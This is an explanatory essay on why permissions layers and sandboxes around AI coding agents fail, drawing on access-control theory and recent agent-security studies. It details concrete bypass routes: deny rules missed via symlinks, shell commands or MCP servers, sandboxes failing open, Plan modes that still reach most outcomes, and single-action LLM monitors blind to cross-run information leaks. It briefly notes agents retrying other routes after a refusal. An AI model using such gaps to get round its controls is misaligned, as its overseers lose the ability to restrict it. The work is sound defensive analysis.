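# How the permissions layer of a deployed AI agent fails even when its design is sound

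## What a permissions layer does, and the ways it can fail

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files, send messages and query databases. The model only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, finds the structured requests in that text, known as tool calls, and carries them out. Models make mistakes, and outsiders can plant misleading instructions in the web pages and documents that an agent reads. Harnesses therefore commonly include a permissions layer, a component separate from the model that decides whether a proposed action may run and stops it if not. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which are both coding agents, have one.

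A permissions layer with a sound design can still let through an action that it should stop, because a sound design doesn't guarantee that the code, the settings or the underlying machine will work as intended. An example helps distinguish these failures. A team lets a coding agent edit a software project. The team keeps the passwords and access keys for its database and cloud account in a file named .env in the project folder. The agent may change the rest of the project, but it must not read that file.

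### The path of one tool call

Suppose the agent has changed some code and the model emits a tool call to run the project's tests. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) describes a call as having five parts: the tool's name, its arguments, a context (the project folder, earlier calls), a budget and some metadata. Before the harness can run the call, code known as the enforcement point intercepts it and passes it to the decision point, which compares it with the policy and returns a verdict. The two points are often in the same program, but they can fail separately. The decision point can return the wrong verdict, or the enforcement point can receive the right verdict and fail to enforce it.

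*Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness for agents that developers embed in other software, writes the decision as a function:

D : T × A × Σ × P → {allow, prompt, deny}

Here T stands for the tools, A for the possible arguments, Σ for the state of the running system and P for the policy in force. Even a faultless D gives a bad verdict if the harness passes it a stale state or a misread argument. P has several sources, which in Agentao are fixed safety checks, restrictions for the current run, rules from the user or the host program, mode presets, and each tool's defaults.

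If the layer denies a call, the model gets an error message and may try something else. ARM, the layer that *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes, never forwards a denied call to the server that would execute it, and it records every decision in an audit log. Results also pass through the layer, so it can inspect them before the model sees them. Sigdel and Baral use this step to remove secrets from the output. In the example, this gives the team a second chance to keep the database password from the model if the tests print it. The team should not rely on it, because Sigdel and Baral's detector recognised 87.5 percent of the secrets they planted in tool output.

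If the verdict is allow, the harness starts the command, perhaps inside a sandbox, where the operating system or the network limits what a process can reach. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that Claude Code checks a command's text against its permission rules before the command runs, whereas the sandbox uses the operating system to restrict the running process and everything it starts. The restriction holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* divides Codex in the same way, into a sandbox mode (what a command can technically do) and an approval policy (when the agent must stop and ask).

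Sending the new code to GitHub, the hosting service, takes two more steps that running tests may not need, because GitHub requires proof of who is asking. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a system that first confirms that the agent is sending code only to the configured branch, then attaches the authentication token and passes the request on. GitHub then applies its own access check. NIST's *Guide to ABAC Definition and Considerations*, a United States government standard on access control, describes this kind of authorization as evaluating the attributes of the requester, the object and the operation against a policy. GitHub treats the account behind the token as the requester. If that account has wide powers, GitHub will accept requests that the team never meant the agent to make, and the permissions layer is the only check on the path that could have distinguished them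 from intended requests.

### Rules, defaults and checks that cannot finish

Most of these policies have three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets a matching call run without asking anyone, a deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule holds it until a person answers. Since several rules can match one call, their order matters. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule.

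Anthropic lists a longer sequence of six steps for developers who build their own agents on the same harness: hooks (small check programs that the developer supplies), deny rules, ask rules, the session's permission mode, allow rules, and a callback (a function in the developer's own code that decides any call not yet settled). A call approved at an earlier step never reaches the callback. If developers put their checks in the callback but also list a tool as pre-approved, calls to that tool skip those checks and run without any error.

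When no rule matches an action, a layer that uses default deny refuses it, or at least asks for approval. Codex's optional network proxy uses default deny, so once a team turns it on, commands can reach only the outside addresses that someone has listed. The decision engine in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) uses default allow. Its rules describe suspicious flows of information, and it returns allow when none of them applies. If somebody forgets a rule, default deny causes an interruption, whereas default allow may let a secret leak.

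Products mix the two. Claude Code in its ordinary mode asks before most changes, but it lets the agent read files in the working folder without any rule. The team in the example therefore has to write a deny rule to keep the agent from reading .env.

Stricter permissions make tasks more likely to fail, and Sigdel and Baral tried to measure by how much. They replayed recorded tool calls in 225 runs, corrupted a fifth of the eligible calls into unsafe or invalid ones, and compared five levels of policy. With no policy, with type checks alone, and with lists of allowed and denied tools, the layer stopped none of the unsafe actions. Adding constraints on arguments and budgets stopped 59.7 percent, and adding approvals and redaction stopped 68.1 percent, while the share of tasks that succeeded fell from 35.6 to 6.7 percent. The tools were simulated and no language model took part, so the percentages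 are weak evidence about a live agent. The zero for tool lists is more likely to apply to one, because a rule that checks only the name of the file-reading tool cannot distinguish the project's source code from .env.

When the layer cannot complete a check, it fails closed if it refuses the action and fails open if it permits it. Codex can send approval requests to a second model for review, and if that review crashes, returns an unreadable answer or takes too long, the action does not run. Claude Code's sandbox has failed open by default. When a required package is missing or the platform is unsupported, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, unless an administrator has set failIfUnavailable. This default lets a developer on an unsupported machine keep working, and the permission rules still apply, but it is the wrong choice for a team that counted on the sandbox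 to guard .env. MITRE's standard catalogue of software weaknesses covers the broader class of such errors in *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025*, titled "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions".

The two properties are independent. A layer can refuse every call that no rule covers and still fail open when the program that reads the rules crashes.

### What counts as a correct design

A permissions layer is correctly designed if it is separate from the model, checks every action before it runs, and refuses by default. These conditions draw on the reference monitor, an older concept from operating-system security for a check that no request can bypass.

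Keeping the permissions layer separate from the model matters because a model does not reliably stay within its permissions. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) reports that language models could not dependably keep to a list of permitted tools even when the prompt named each one. A proxy outside the model reduced unauthorized calls to zero by filtering the tools on offer and checking each call again. The paper states that this result assumes nobody has stolen the key that signs the agent's identity or tampered with the registry of tools, and that the agent does not hand its work to another agent with broader permissions.

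All of this describes the design, which the installed system may not match. Even if the design puts the layer on every route, the installed system may contain a route that the design doesn't include, and an action can bypass the layer by taking it. If the designers had decided to leave that route unchecked, the design itself would be at fault, and the remedy would be different. It isn't always easy to tell which of the two has happened in a real product. Claude Code, which allows reading by default, meets the third condition only in part.

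### Three versions of one policy

"The policy" can mean three things. The intended policy is what the responsible people want the agent to be able to do. The written policy is what the configuration records. The enforced policy is what the running system permits and blocks. The dangerous actions are those the system permits but the intended policy does not. Needless refusals occur when the system blocks an action that the intended policy allows.

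W is easy to inspect because it is in a file. The team can find E only by studying or testing the system. People may hold I only in their heads, without having fully decided it. Reading the file shows only W, but it is easy to assume that it shows all three.

Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) show in *AuthorityLens* that a setting can restrict an agent much less than its name suggests. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a credentials file, and worked out which of them an agent could bring about under 13 configurations of Codex and two other coding agents, OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. OpenCode's Plan configuration forbids the main agent to use the ordinary file-editing tool, yet it can reach the same 537 outcomes as the Build configuration, because Plan leaves the agent its command shell and lets it delegate to other agents that also have one.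 Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of reachable outcomes drops from 552 to 76.

Chen and colleagues were surprised to find that Codex's more cautious modes forbid almost nothing. Those modes reached 597 outcomes, compared with 599 in Full Access mode, though 279 of the 597 also need the consent of a user or a reviewing model. The researchers combined source-code inspection with controlled experiments on fixed versions. They may have missed routes, so their counts of reachable outcomes are lower bounds. They also measured what is possible under each configuration, not what an agent is likely to do.

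### Five ways to fail

The team has written a deny rule to stop the agent from reading the team's .env file, but one day the database password turns up in the agent's context. This could have happened in five ways.

**An implementation defect** is an error in the layer's code that makes it decide or enforce differently from the written policy. Suppose the credentials are in a shared folder that the project reaches through a symbolic link (a file-system entry that points to another location), and the team wrote its rule using the link's path. In versions of Claude Code before 2.1.268, the rule did not apply when a request used the folder's real path. Anthropic's documentation mentions this behaviour without calling it a defect, but it fits the definition because the rule covered the folder and the code did not apply it. The team could not have found the fault by checking its settings, and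 would need to update Claude Code to fix it.

**A misconfiguration** is a setting that makes correct code enforce something other than the intended policy. Path rules are easy to misconfigure. In Claude Code's permission rules, a path with a single leading slash starts from a folder that depends on which settings file contains the rule. A developer who puts a rule for a project's secrets folder into their personal settings therefore protects a folder inside Claude Code's own configuration directory instead. In the same product's sandbox settings, however, a single leading slash means the root of the disk. Other settings have no effect. A .claudeignore file doesn't hide anything from the agent, despite its name, and a path rule for the Write tool never matches a call, because Claude Code checks all file changes against rules for Edit. The fix is to correct the setting and then try the forbidden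 action in a safe copy, because a rule with no effect looks the same as a working one until someone tests it.

**A coverage gap** is a route to the effect that bypasses the layer. The deny rule on .env covers Claude Code's own file tools and the common file commands it recognises in a shell command, but not a program that opens the file itself. A test suite that needs the database may well do that, so the layer can approve the earlier, harmless request to run the tests without checking whether they read .env.

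Anthropic documents this limit and recommends the sandbox for it. Claude Code merges the team's deny rules into the sandbox's configuration, so when the sandbox is on, the operating system blocks any sandboxed program from reading the file. This can break tests that need the password, and the team then has to give them a separate password that protects little of value. Anthropic notes in its comparison of isolation methods that the built-in file tools, hooks and MCP servers still run outside the sandbox, directly on the host machine. (An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard.) An MCP server with access to the project's files therefore gives the agent another way to read .env. To prevent this, the team has to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine, or use a server that cannot read the file.

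**Drift** occurs when a check or setting that used to be right becomes wrong because something around it changes. If a colleague renames the credentials file, a rule that lists the old name no longer protects it. Operating system changes can have a similar effect. From Ubuntu 24.04 onwards, the default security policy prevents the program that Claude Code's sandbox relies on from setting up isolation until an administrator adds an exception. Updates to the permissions layer itself can also cause drift. Before version 2.1.268 of Claude Code, a general deny rule on the tool that fetches web pages also blocked the agent from reading artifacts, which are pages that the product publishes on Anthropic's site. That version removed the block, so an organisation that relied on the rule for this purpose lost the protection without changing its settings. The same update repaired the symbolic-link fault,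 so tests should be repeated after every change, including those that look like improvements.

With **a misstated policy**, every part of the machinery works, but the written rule doesn't express what the team meant. The team denied access to the .env file because it wanted to keep the agent from learning its credentials. If a developer's cloud keys also sit in their home directory, the .env rule doesn't cover them, and Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read such files unless someone adds them to a deny list. Anthropic gives another example, a rule meant to confine a download program to GitHub addresses. The rule compares text, so it misses the same request when the options come in a different order or the address is in a variable.

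Misstatement and misconfiguration can look alike from outside, since both leave a gap between I and W. Asking whoever wrote the rule what it does will usually separate them. Someone who has misconfigured the layer will describe the rule incorrectly, while someone who has misstated the policy will describe it correctly without noticing that it doesn't serve its purpose. Several kinds of failure can also occur together. For example, a sandbox that stops working after an upgrade does no harm if the layer fails closed, but exposes .env if the layer fails open.

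### Two cases that are not failures of the layer

Suppose the agent leaves .env alone but deletes a module that the team needed. The team wanted the agent to be free to edit the project, and the settings recorded that, so the layer permitted the deletion. This caused real harm, but the layer enforced its policy correctly. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agent security, gives the example of an agent with permission to read email. The agent can use that permission to summarise meeting notes or to pull out password-reset links, depending on what the text it reads leads it to do. The survey concludes that fixed permissions cannot govern agents at all, and that permissions should tighten as confidence in the agent's inputs falls. It may be right about what policies should be able to express, but that is an argument for a different policy. An investigator who wants to know whether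 the layer did its job has to judge it by the policy that the responsible people had chosen.

The line is not always sharp. If the team would have forbidden deleting whole modules had anyone raised it, and the layer could have expressed that rule, then the policy was misstated after all. Much depends on how firmly the team had decided beforehand, and once something has gone wrong, people are tempted to remember a firmer intention than they had.

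In the other case, the team never wrote a deny rule. It only asked the model, in the instructions the model reads at the start of each session, not to open .env, and the agent opened it anyway. Anthropic states that such instructions in Claude Code shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the harness allows. The permissions layer received a request to read a file in the working folder, found no rule against it, and allowed it, as its settings required. The code has no defect, so an update will not help. The team told the model its intended policy but did not include it in the permissions layer's written policy.

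## What theory and proofs guarantee

The conditions for a correct design come from a study for the United States Air Force, which in the early 1970s wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) considered the main threat to be a user with a legitimate account who writes a program to reach other people's data. He and his panel proposed the reference monitor as a defence. It checks every attempt to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. An AI agent that follows a planted instruction is in much the same position as that user, because it also has a valid account and can run programs.

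### Three requirements and what breaks them

Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A coverage gap means the mechanism isn't always invoked. Anderson's example was a Honeywell computer whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. The operating system suspended that check while it did work on a program's behalf, such as input and output. Anderson argued that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements. On the Honeywell machine, the exempt code came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. By the same argument, an MCP server's code is part of what protects .env if the server can read the project folder, even if the team has never looked at that code.

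The layer stops being tamper-proof when the agent can change the layer's code or settings. The cause may be a misconfiguration, such as storing the settings file in a folder the agent can edit. It may also be a coverage gap, where the file tools block edits to the settings but the shell allows them.

The size requirement exists because implementations can have defects. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), point out that people don't notice an unwanted access path during normal use, since normal use rarely includes attempts to do forbidden things. Somebody has to read the code line by line, which is feasible only if there is little of it. Testing is a poor substitute because, as Anderson observed, a system's security remains unknown even after a team of hired attackers fails to break in.

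Several of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles explain particular failures. One is default deny, which they prefer partly because people notice its mistakes. A user soon complains when it wrongly refuses something, but nobody complains when a rule meant to block access wrongly lets something through, as the team's deny rule for .env might.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, in "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems", requires a check on every access, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because that result has to change whenever someone's authority changes. An "always allow" that a developer clicked months ago is one such remembered result, and it can become wrong as circumstances change.

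The principle of psychological acceptability covers misconfigurations and misstated policies. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that people will make errors if they have to translate their idea of what needs protecting into a very different language.

Either of these failures can occur even when a system meets all three of Anderson's requirements. His mechanism enforces whatever list an outside authority supplies, so a small, tamper-proof layer that checks every call will still enforce a bad list.

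### Whether a right can leak

Saltzer and Schroeder asked, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Checking the file's access control list for his name isn't enough to answer this, because he might be able to change the list, or to change who may change it, and so on.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether a computer could settle such questions in general. They modelled a protection system as a table with a row for every subject (a user or running program) and a column for every object (such as a file). Each cell holds the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command first tests whether certain rights are present. If they are, it can enter or delete rights and create or destroy subjects or objects. In one of their examples, Sam creates a file called Data, which makes him its owner, and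 then uses an owner-only command to let Joe read it.

A command leaks a right when it enters that right in a table cell that did not already hold it. The starting table is unsafe for the right if some sequence of commands ends in a leak. By this definition, Sam's gift to Joe is a leak even though Sam intended it. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest removing the trusted subjects from the table before asking whether the remaining subjects can spread the right among themselves.

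No algorithm can determine for every protection system whether a right can leak. The proof uses access rights to build a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject holds to itself. Each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order. One more right marks the position of the machine's reading head and its current state. Every move of the machine corresponds to a command that deletes some rights and adds others, and when the machine reaches its final state, the right that stands for that state leaks. An algorithm that could always predict leaks could therefore predict whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which mathematicians already knew was impossible.

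Harrison and colleagues stress that people can still prove a particular system safe, and that algorithms can decide safety for restricted classes of systems. One such class is systems whose commands each perform a single operation, though Harrison and colleagues considered it too limited to be of much use. Safety is also decidable if no command can create new subjects or objects, but the computation may be impractically long. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the much-studied original paper that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported. One was in a proof about how hard the single-operation case is, but the general undecidability theorem still holds.

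If the team fixes an agent's permissions before the session starts, and neither the agent nor anything it launches can change them, no right can leak in this sense. It is harder to tell whether a right can leak when the agent can create helper agents, pass permissions to them or edit its own settings. Chen and colleagues kept to a manageable case by checking 599 listed outcomes under fixed configurations.

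### What a monitor of one run can enforce

Even with fixed permissions, there are some policies that no monitor can enforce just by watching a program run. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that observe a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break the policy. These mechanisms have a record of what the program has done so far, but no information about what it will do next or what it would have done with different inputs.

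Schneider defines a policy broadly, as any test that a set of possible runs either passes or fails. A monitor of single runs can enforce the policy P on a set of runs S only if P reduces to a test p on each run by itself:

P(S) is true exactly when p(σ) is true for every run σ in S

Two more conditions follow because the monitor has no information about a run's future steps. Once a run has broken the policy, no later step may bring it back into compliance, because the program might end before that step. Every violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties. Informally, they require that some bad thing never happens.

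Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It switches to the second when the program reads a file, and then blocks every send. A layer that checks each call without a record of earlier ones can't enforce even this rule exactly. To prevent every violation, it would have to block all sends or all file reads.

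Ordinary access control is a safety property because it requires that something bad, a forbidden operation, never happens. A guarantee that nobody waits forever for a resource is not a safety property, because any finite wait might still end. It becomes a safety property if it sets a maximum waiting time.

Information flow is a worse problem because whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor watching a single run can't observe that. It can only enforce a stricter policy, such as the rule against sending after reading. That rule keeps file contents from leaking through messages, but it also blocks every harmless message that follows a read.

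Later researchers proved that monitors can enforce somewhat more policies if they can suppress or insert actions instead of just halting the program. A permissions layer does something similar when it blocks one call and lets the agent continue, but it still checks one run at a time.

### Calls that are each allowed

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies these limits to AI agents. It defines a compositional authorization failure as a run, or a set of runs, in which every action passes its own check but the whole violates the global policy. That policy requires the agent to stay within the user's task, disclose only what its purpose allows, avoid passing on material from the wrong sources, respect consent, and use delegated authority only after a fresh check.

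Some of these failures happen within one run. In a calendar task, each disclosure can be acceptable while the total exceeds what the user agreed to. Pandey and colleagues gave this task to an agent built on the model Qwen3-30B, and it overshared in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still overshared in 20 of 60 runs. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented all the oversharing and blocked none of the 60 runs of a harmless control task. An agent built on a second model, Gemma-4, never overshared, so the failure rate depends heavily on the model.

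The main result concerns a failure that appears only when someone compares runs. A scheduling assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free, but nothing it discloses may depend on why the user is busy. Suppose the assistant offers slot 10 when the busy time is an ordinary meeting, but slot 11 when it is a confidential job interview, even though the same slots are free in both cases. The user is free at the offered time in each case, and the assistant is permitted to offer it. Yet a colleague who knows the pattern can tell from the offer what sort of appointment the user has.

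Pandey and colleagues write the purpose rule as a condition on every pair of runs t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′))

In this rule, low is the declared purpose and other non-sensitive inputs, hi is the sensitive context, and D picks out the part of that context that the purpose allows the agent to use (here, which slots are free). The agent's disclosure is obs, and α keeps the parts of it that matter to the policy, such as the slots offered. The two calendar runs agree on everything to the left of "then" and differ on the right, so together they break the rule.

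The impossibility proof is short. The rule requires runs to agree with each other, and any run agrees with itself, so a single run can't break the rule on its own. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never flags a compliant run therefore can't flag anything, however sophisticated it is, so it misses every violation.

Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as judges on ten scenarios like the one above. They presented each scenario three times and asked the judge to approve or block one action at a time.

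| What the judge saw | Times it blocked or flagged, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The violating pair, one action at a time | 0 for eight judges, 3 for Kimi-K2.6 |
| A harmless pair, one action at a time | 0 for seven judges, 1 for Kimi-K2.6, 2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| An openly forbidden forwarding of data | 30 for all nine |
| Both runs of the violating pair together | 30 for eight judges, 17 for Llama-4-Maverick |

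Kimi's three blocks are about as rare as the blocks on harmless runs, so they probably reflect general caution. All nine judges stopped the openly forbidden action every time, so they weren't lax. They could detect the violation only when given both runs. The experiment is better read as a demonstration of the theorem than as a measure of the judges' quality, and its ten synthetic scenarios can't show how common such leaks are.

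Pandey and colleagues also looked for the leak in a working agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found none in 80 scheduling episodes. They calculated with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at most 3.7 percent. Their first analysis had seemed to show a strong hidden signal, but when they read the raw output, they saw that their software had counted an incidental difference in wording. A language model's answers also vary by chance, so an auditor who compares runs needs many of them and gets a statistical answer.

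The theorem applies only to monitors that raise no false alarms. A team that can tolerate some false alarms could block every disclosure once the agent has read the reasons for the appointments. It may be simpler to give the agent a calendar that shows only free and busy times. Pandey and colleagues note that this falls outside their theorem, because it changes what the agent sees instead of what the monitor checks. Without one of these changes, the written policy will misstate what the user meant, since no rule about single calls can express it.

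### What a proof leaves out

Proving a permissions layer correct involves two tasks, which Anderson separated. One is to prove that a model of the system is secure, and the other is to show that the real system corresponds to the model. He also listed what his principles assumed, including reliable identification of users, protected communications and working hardware.

Amazon Web Services has described both tasks in unusual detail for Cedar, an open-source language for writing authorization policies for applications in general. Cedar's engine acts as a decision point. An application sends it a request that names who wants to do what to which resource, and the engine returns allow or deny. It allows a request only if at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy does.

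*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) explains that the developers wrote the engine twice, once as a compact model in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and once as production code in Rust. The model takes 1,673 lines, the proofs about it 5,714 and the corresponding production code 15,693. The team didn't try to prove the Rust code correct because it judged the tools for that too limited.

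The proofs establish seven properties of the model. A matching forbid policy always overrides any permit policy, a request that no permit policy matches is denied, and every allowed request matches at least one permit policy. Neither the order of the policies nor skipping irrelevant ones affects the decision. Policies that pass Cedar's validator, which checks them for mistakes before use, never cause type errors, and every function in the model finishes running.

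The developers use differential testing to check that the production code matches the model. A program generates millions of random policies and requests and runs them through both, and any disagreement exposes a bug. Where no model exists, the developers test properties of the production code directly. For example, they print a policy as text, read it back in and check that nothing has changed. Each test runs for six hours every day.

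| Method | Part of Cedar | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Validator | 4 |
| Comparison of model and production code | Authorizer, including policy evaluation | 6 |
| Comparison of model and production code | Validator | 4 |
| Property test | Parser | 6 |
| Property test | Formatter | 2 |
| Property test | Validator | 3 |

During Cedar's development, proofs found 4 bugs and testing found 21. The counts aren't directly comparable because the two methods examined different things, but each found bugs that the other would probably have missed. One of the four was that the validator might never finish, which Disselkoen and colleagues think testing would have been unlikely to reveal. Tests of the parser and formatter found eight of the 21, and the proofs did not cover the parser because it had no model. Differential testing also exposed a bug in an outside package that Cedar used to read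 internet addresses, and the developers eventually wrote their own replacement.

A correct proof can also mislead someone who reads it too quickly. Cedar's engine ignores any policy that causes an error during evaluation. Suppose a team writes a forbid policy for credentials files but misspells the attribute it tests. The resulting error makes this one rule fail open, so a request for such a file goes through if a permit policy covers it. The theorem that a matching forbid policy always wins is still true, because the misspelled policy never matched. The validator catches the mistake if the team runs it and real requests have the form the team declared.

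Cedar's design also lets a program compare two sets of policies and either prove that they allow exactly the same requests or find a request on which they differ. *Cedar* (2024), a companion paper about the language's design, gives the example of a developer who reorganises policies and wants to be sure that no permission has changed. The comparison is a strong check against accidental changes to the written policy, but it can't show whether the original policy was what anybody wanted.

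In the Cedar paper, developers describe their own work, but outsiders have also examined verified systems. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three distributed systems whose creators had published machine-checked proofs. Such systems run across several computers, and the protocols that coordinate those computers are notoriously hard to get right. Through code review and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

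None of the 16 bugs was in the verified protocols, so the proofs held where they applied. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, such as the code that handles the network and files. The rest were in the specifications and the verification tools. In a permissions layer, a team can look for similar bugs in the code that turns a tool call into a request for the decision point and the code that acts on the answer. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool to test such boundaries, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

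### Counting the misses

A layer that sometimes makes mistakes can still be useful, and some arithmetic shows how useful. To block a forbidden call, the decision point has to answer "deny" and the denial has to take effect:

P(block) = P(deny) × P(denial takes effect, given deny)

In a hypothetical example, the decision point correctly denies 99 percent of forbidden calls, and 99.5 percent of those denials take effect. The layer then blocks 0.99 × 0.995 = 98.505 percent of forbidden calls and misses 1.495 percent.

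The expected number of misses is this rate times the number of forbidden calls the agent attempts. If an organisation's agents make 200,000 calls a month and one in 200 is forbidden, it should expect about 15 misses among the 1,000 forbidden calls. Perfect enforcement would still leave 10 misses, and perfect decisions would leave 5, so it helps to find out which is weaker before trying to improve either.

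When a single miss would be serious, the chance of at least one miss matters more. If the layer misses each forbidden call with probability m, independently of the others, the chance of at least one miss in n forbidden calls is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ. Even a layer that misses only one in 10,000 has a 9.5 percent chance of letting through at least one of 1,000 forbidden calls.

After n independent tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, which agrees with the 3.7 percent that Pandey and colleagues calculated from 80 episodes. To support a claimed failure rate of one in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

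### Why the errors are not independent

These last two calculations assume that misses are independent, but a software defect responds to particular inputs, and the same input under the same conditions usually gives the same result. A miss rate of 1 percent may mean that the layer handles 99 kinds of call correctly and always gets the hundredth wrong. The expected number of misses stays the same if the mix of calls does, but the misses come in clusters. A team may see none for months and then, after an agent takes up a new kind of task, see one every day. Tests that leave out the kind of call that fails will all pass, no matter how many there are.

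Agents make this worse because they may try another way after a refusal. If each new attempt had an independent 1.495 percent chance of being wrongly allowed, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 14 percent of the time. The real figure could be much higher or lower, depending on whether the agent's alternatives include the kind of call that the layer wrongly allows.

The independence assumption does the most damage when a team adds a second layer. The chance that both layers miss a call is

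P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

Suppose each of two layers misses 1 percent of forbidden calls. Out of 10,000 forbidden calls, one layer alone would let through about 100, and the two together would let through about 1 if their errors are independent.

Now suppose that both layers use the same parser to work out which file a command will open, and that for 0.5 percent of forbidden calls the parser returns the wrong file. Both layers then check the wrong name against their rules and allow the call. Their remaining misses have separate causes and are independent. Each layer still misses 1 percent when a team tests it alone, but together they miss about 0.5025 percent, which is the shared 0.5 percent plus a tiny share from coincidence. They therefore let through about 50 of every 10,000 forbidden calls, while multiplying their individual miss rates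 gives 1.

Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise the mechanisms that all users depend on, so that a mistake in one would not harm everybody. They were thinking of users who share a computer, but the same reasoning applies to layers that share a library. Schneider's result that two monitors in tandem enforce both of their policies doesn't protect against a fault in that library, because it assumes that each monitor correctly enforces its own policy.

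Layers can share rules and limitations as well as code. Claude Code's sandbox inherits the team's deny rules along with any omissions, such as the forgotten cloud keys. Pandey and colleagues' nine judges came from different developers, but each saw only one action at a time, so a chain of all nine would still have approved the leaking pair in at least 27 of the 30 trials.

A team can get a more realistic figure by measuring the second factor in the formula directly. It collects forbidden calls that the first layer missed, replays them in a safe copy with only the second layer on, and counts how many that layer stops.

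## Security advisories: defects in the code that checks permissions

A security advisory is a published record of a vulnerability, with the affected versions and usually the fix. Many have a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue. Advisories are the most direct evidence of implementation defects, because the people who write them often know which code failed and how the vendor changed it. Release notes also list smaller fixes, often without a CVE number. Most of the defects are of kinds that existed in software before AI agents.

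### Early tools that intercepted system calls

To open a file or reach the network, a program has to ask the operating system, through a request known as a system call. Around 2000, several research groups built tools that intercepted these requests and checked each one against a policy, much as a permissions layer does with tool calls. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) described the mistakes he and his colleagues made over several versions of one such tool, Janus.

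One mistake in Janus was to keep its own copy of information that the operating system already had. One policy allowed a web server to listen on port 80 over the network protocol TCP but not over another, UDP. Janus recorded the protocol of each socket (one end of a network connection) when the program created it, and checked that record later. The developers had overlooked a system call that gives a socket's number to a different socket. After such a call the record was wrong, and Janus could approve what the policy forbade. Experienced Unix programmers had written this code and several other people had reviewed it, but nobody noticed the fault until a rewrite several years later. The fix was to ask the operating system for the protocol each time.

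Janus also used its own code to work out which file a path refers to, and that code got some cases wrong. The developers replaced it with a call to the operating system's code, which shortened their policy engine by several hundred lines.

Other mistakes were coverage gaps, which came from routes that nobody had considered. A program that isn't allowed to open any file can still create one by crashing, because the operating system may save the program's memory to disk. It can also ask a background service to look something up for it.

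Blocking risky operations one at a time worked badly too. Garfinkel considered three ways to stop programs from misusing symbolic links. Banning the creation of links to protected files failed because unsafe links might already exist. Banning the creation or renaming of any links failed because a program could rename the folder around a link. Banning programs from opening links failed because the ban covered only the last part of a path.

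Even a correct refusal could do harm. Some programs start with full administrator rights and then drop most of them. If the sandbox refuses the system call that drops these rights, and the program ignores the error, it keeps running with full rights. Garfinkel found this weakness in several common programs after a casual look. A permissions layer could do similar harm by blocking the one step of a task that would have restricted access to a file.

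### The gap between check and use

Garfinkel's remaining category was the race condition, in which something changes between the check and the action. Watson's 2007 paper *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* showed how much damage this could do. The tools he studied seemed to meet Anderson's three requirements, because they ran inside the protected core of the operating system, intercepted every system call and were small. But some of a system call's details, such as file names and network addresses, stay in the program's own memory. The tool copied them from there to check them, and the operating system later copied them again to act on them. Between the two copies, another part of the program could replace the values.

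Watson demonstrated such attacks against three tools. One of them, the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit, came with 23 policy modules for Unix, and he found at least one such vulnerability in 16 of them. Some let a program do something the policy prohibited. Others made the log record a different action from the one that took place. The modules he describes as unaffected relied on information that the program couldn't change between the check and the action, such as the number that identifies the system call.

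It didn't help if the gap was short. The time available differed about tenfold between tools, yet the attacks succeeded every time.

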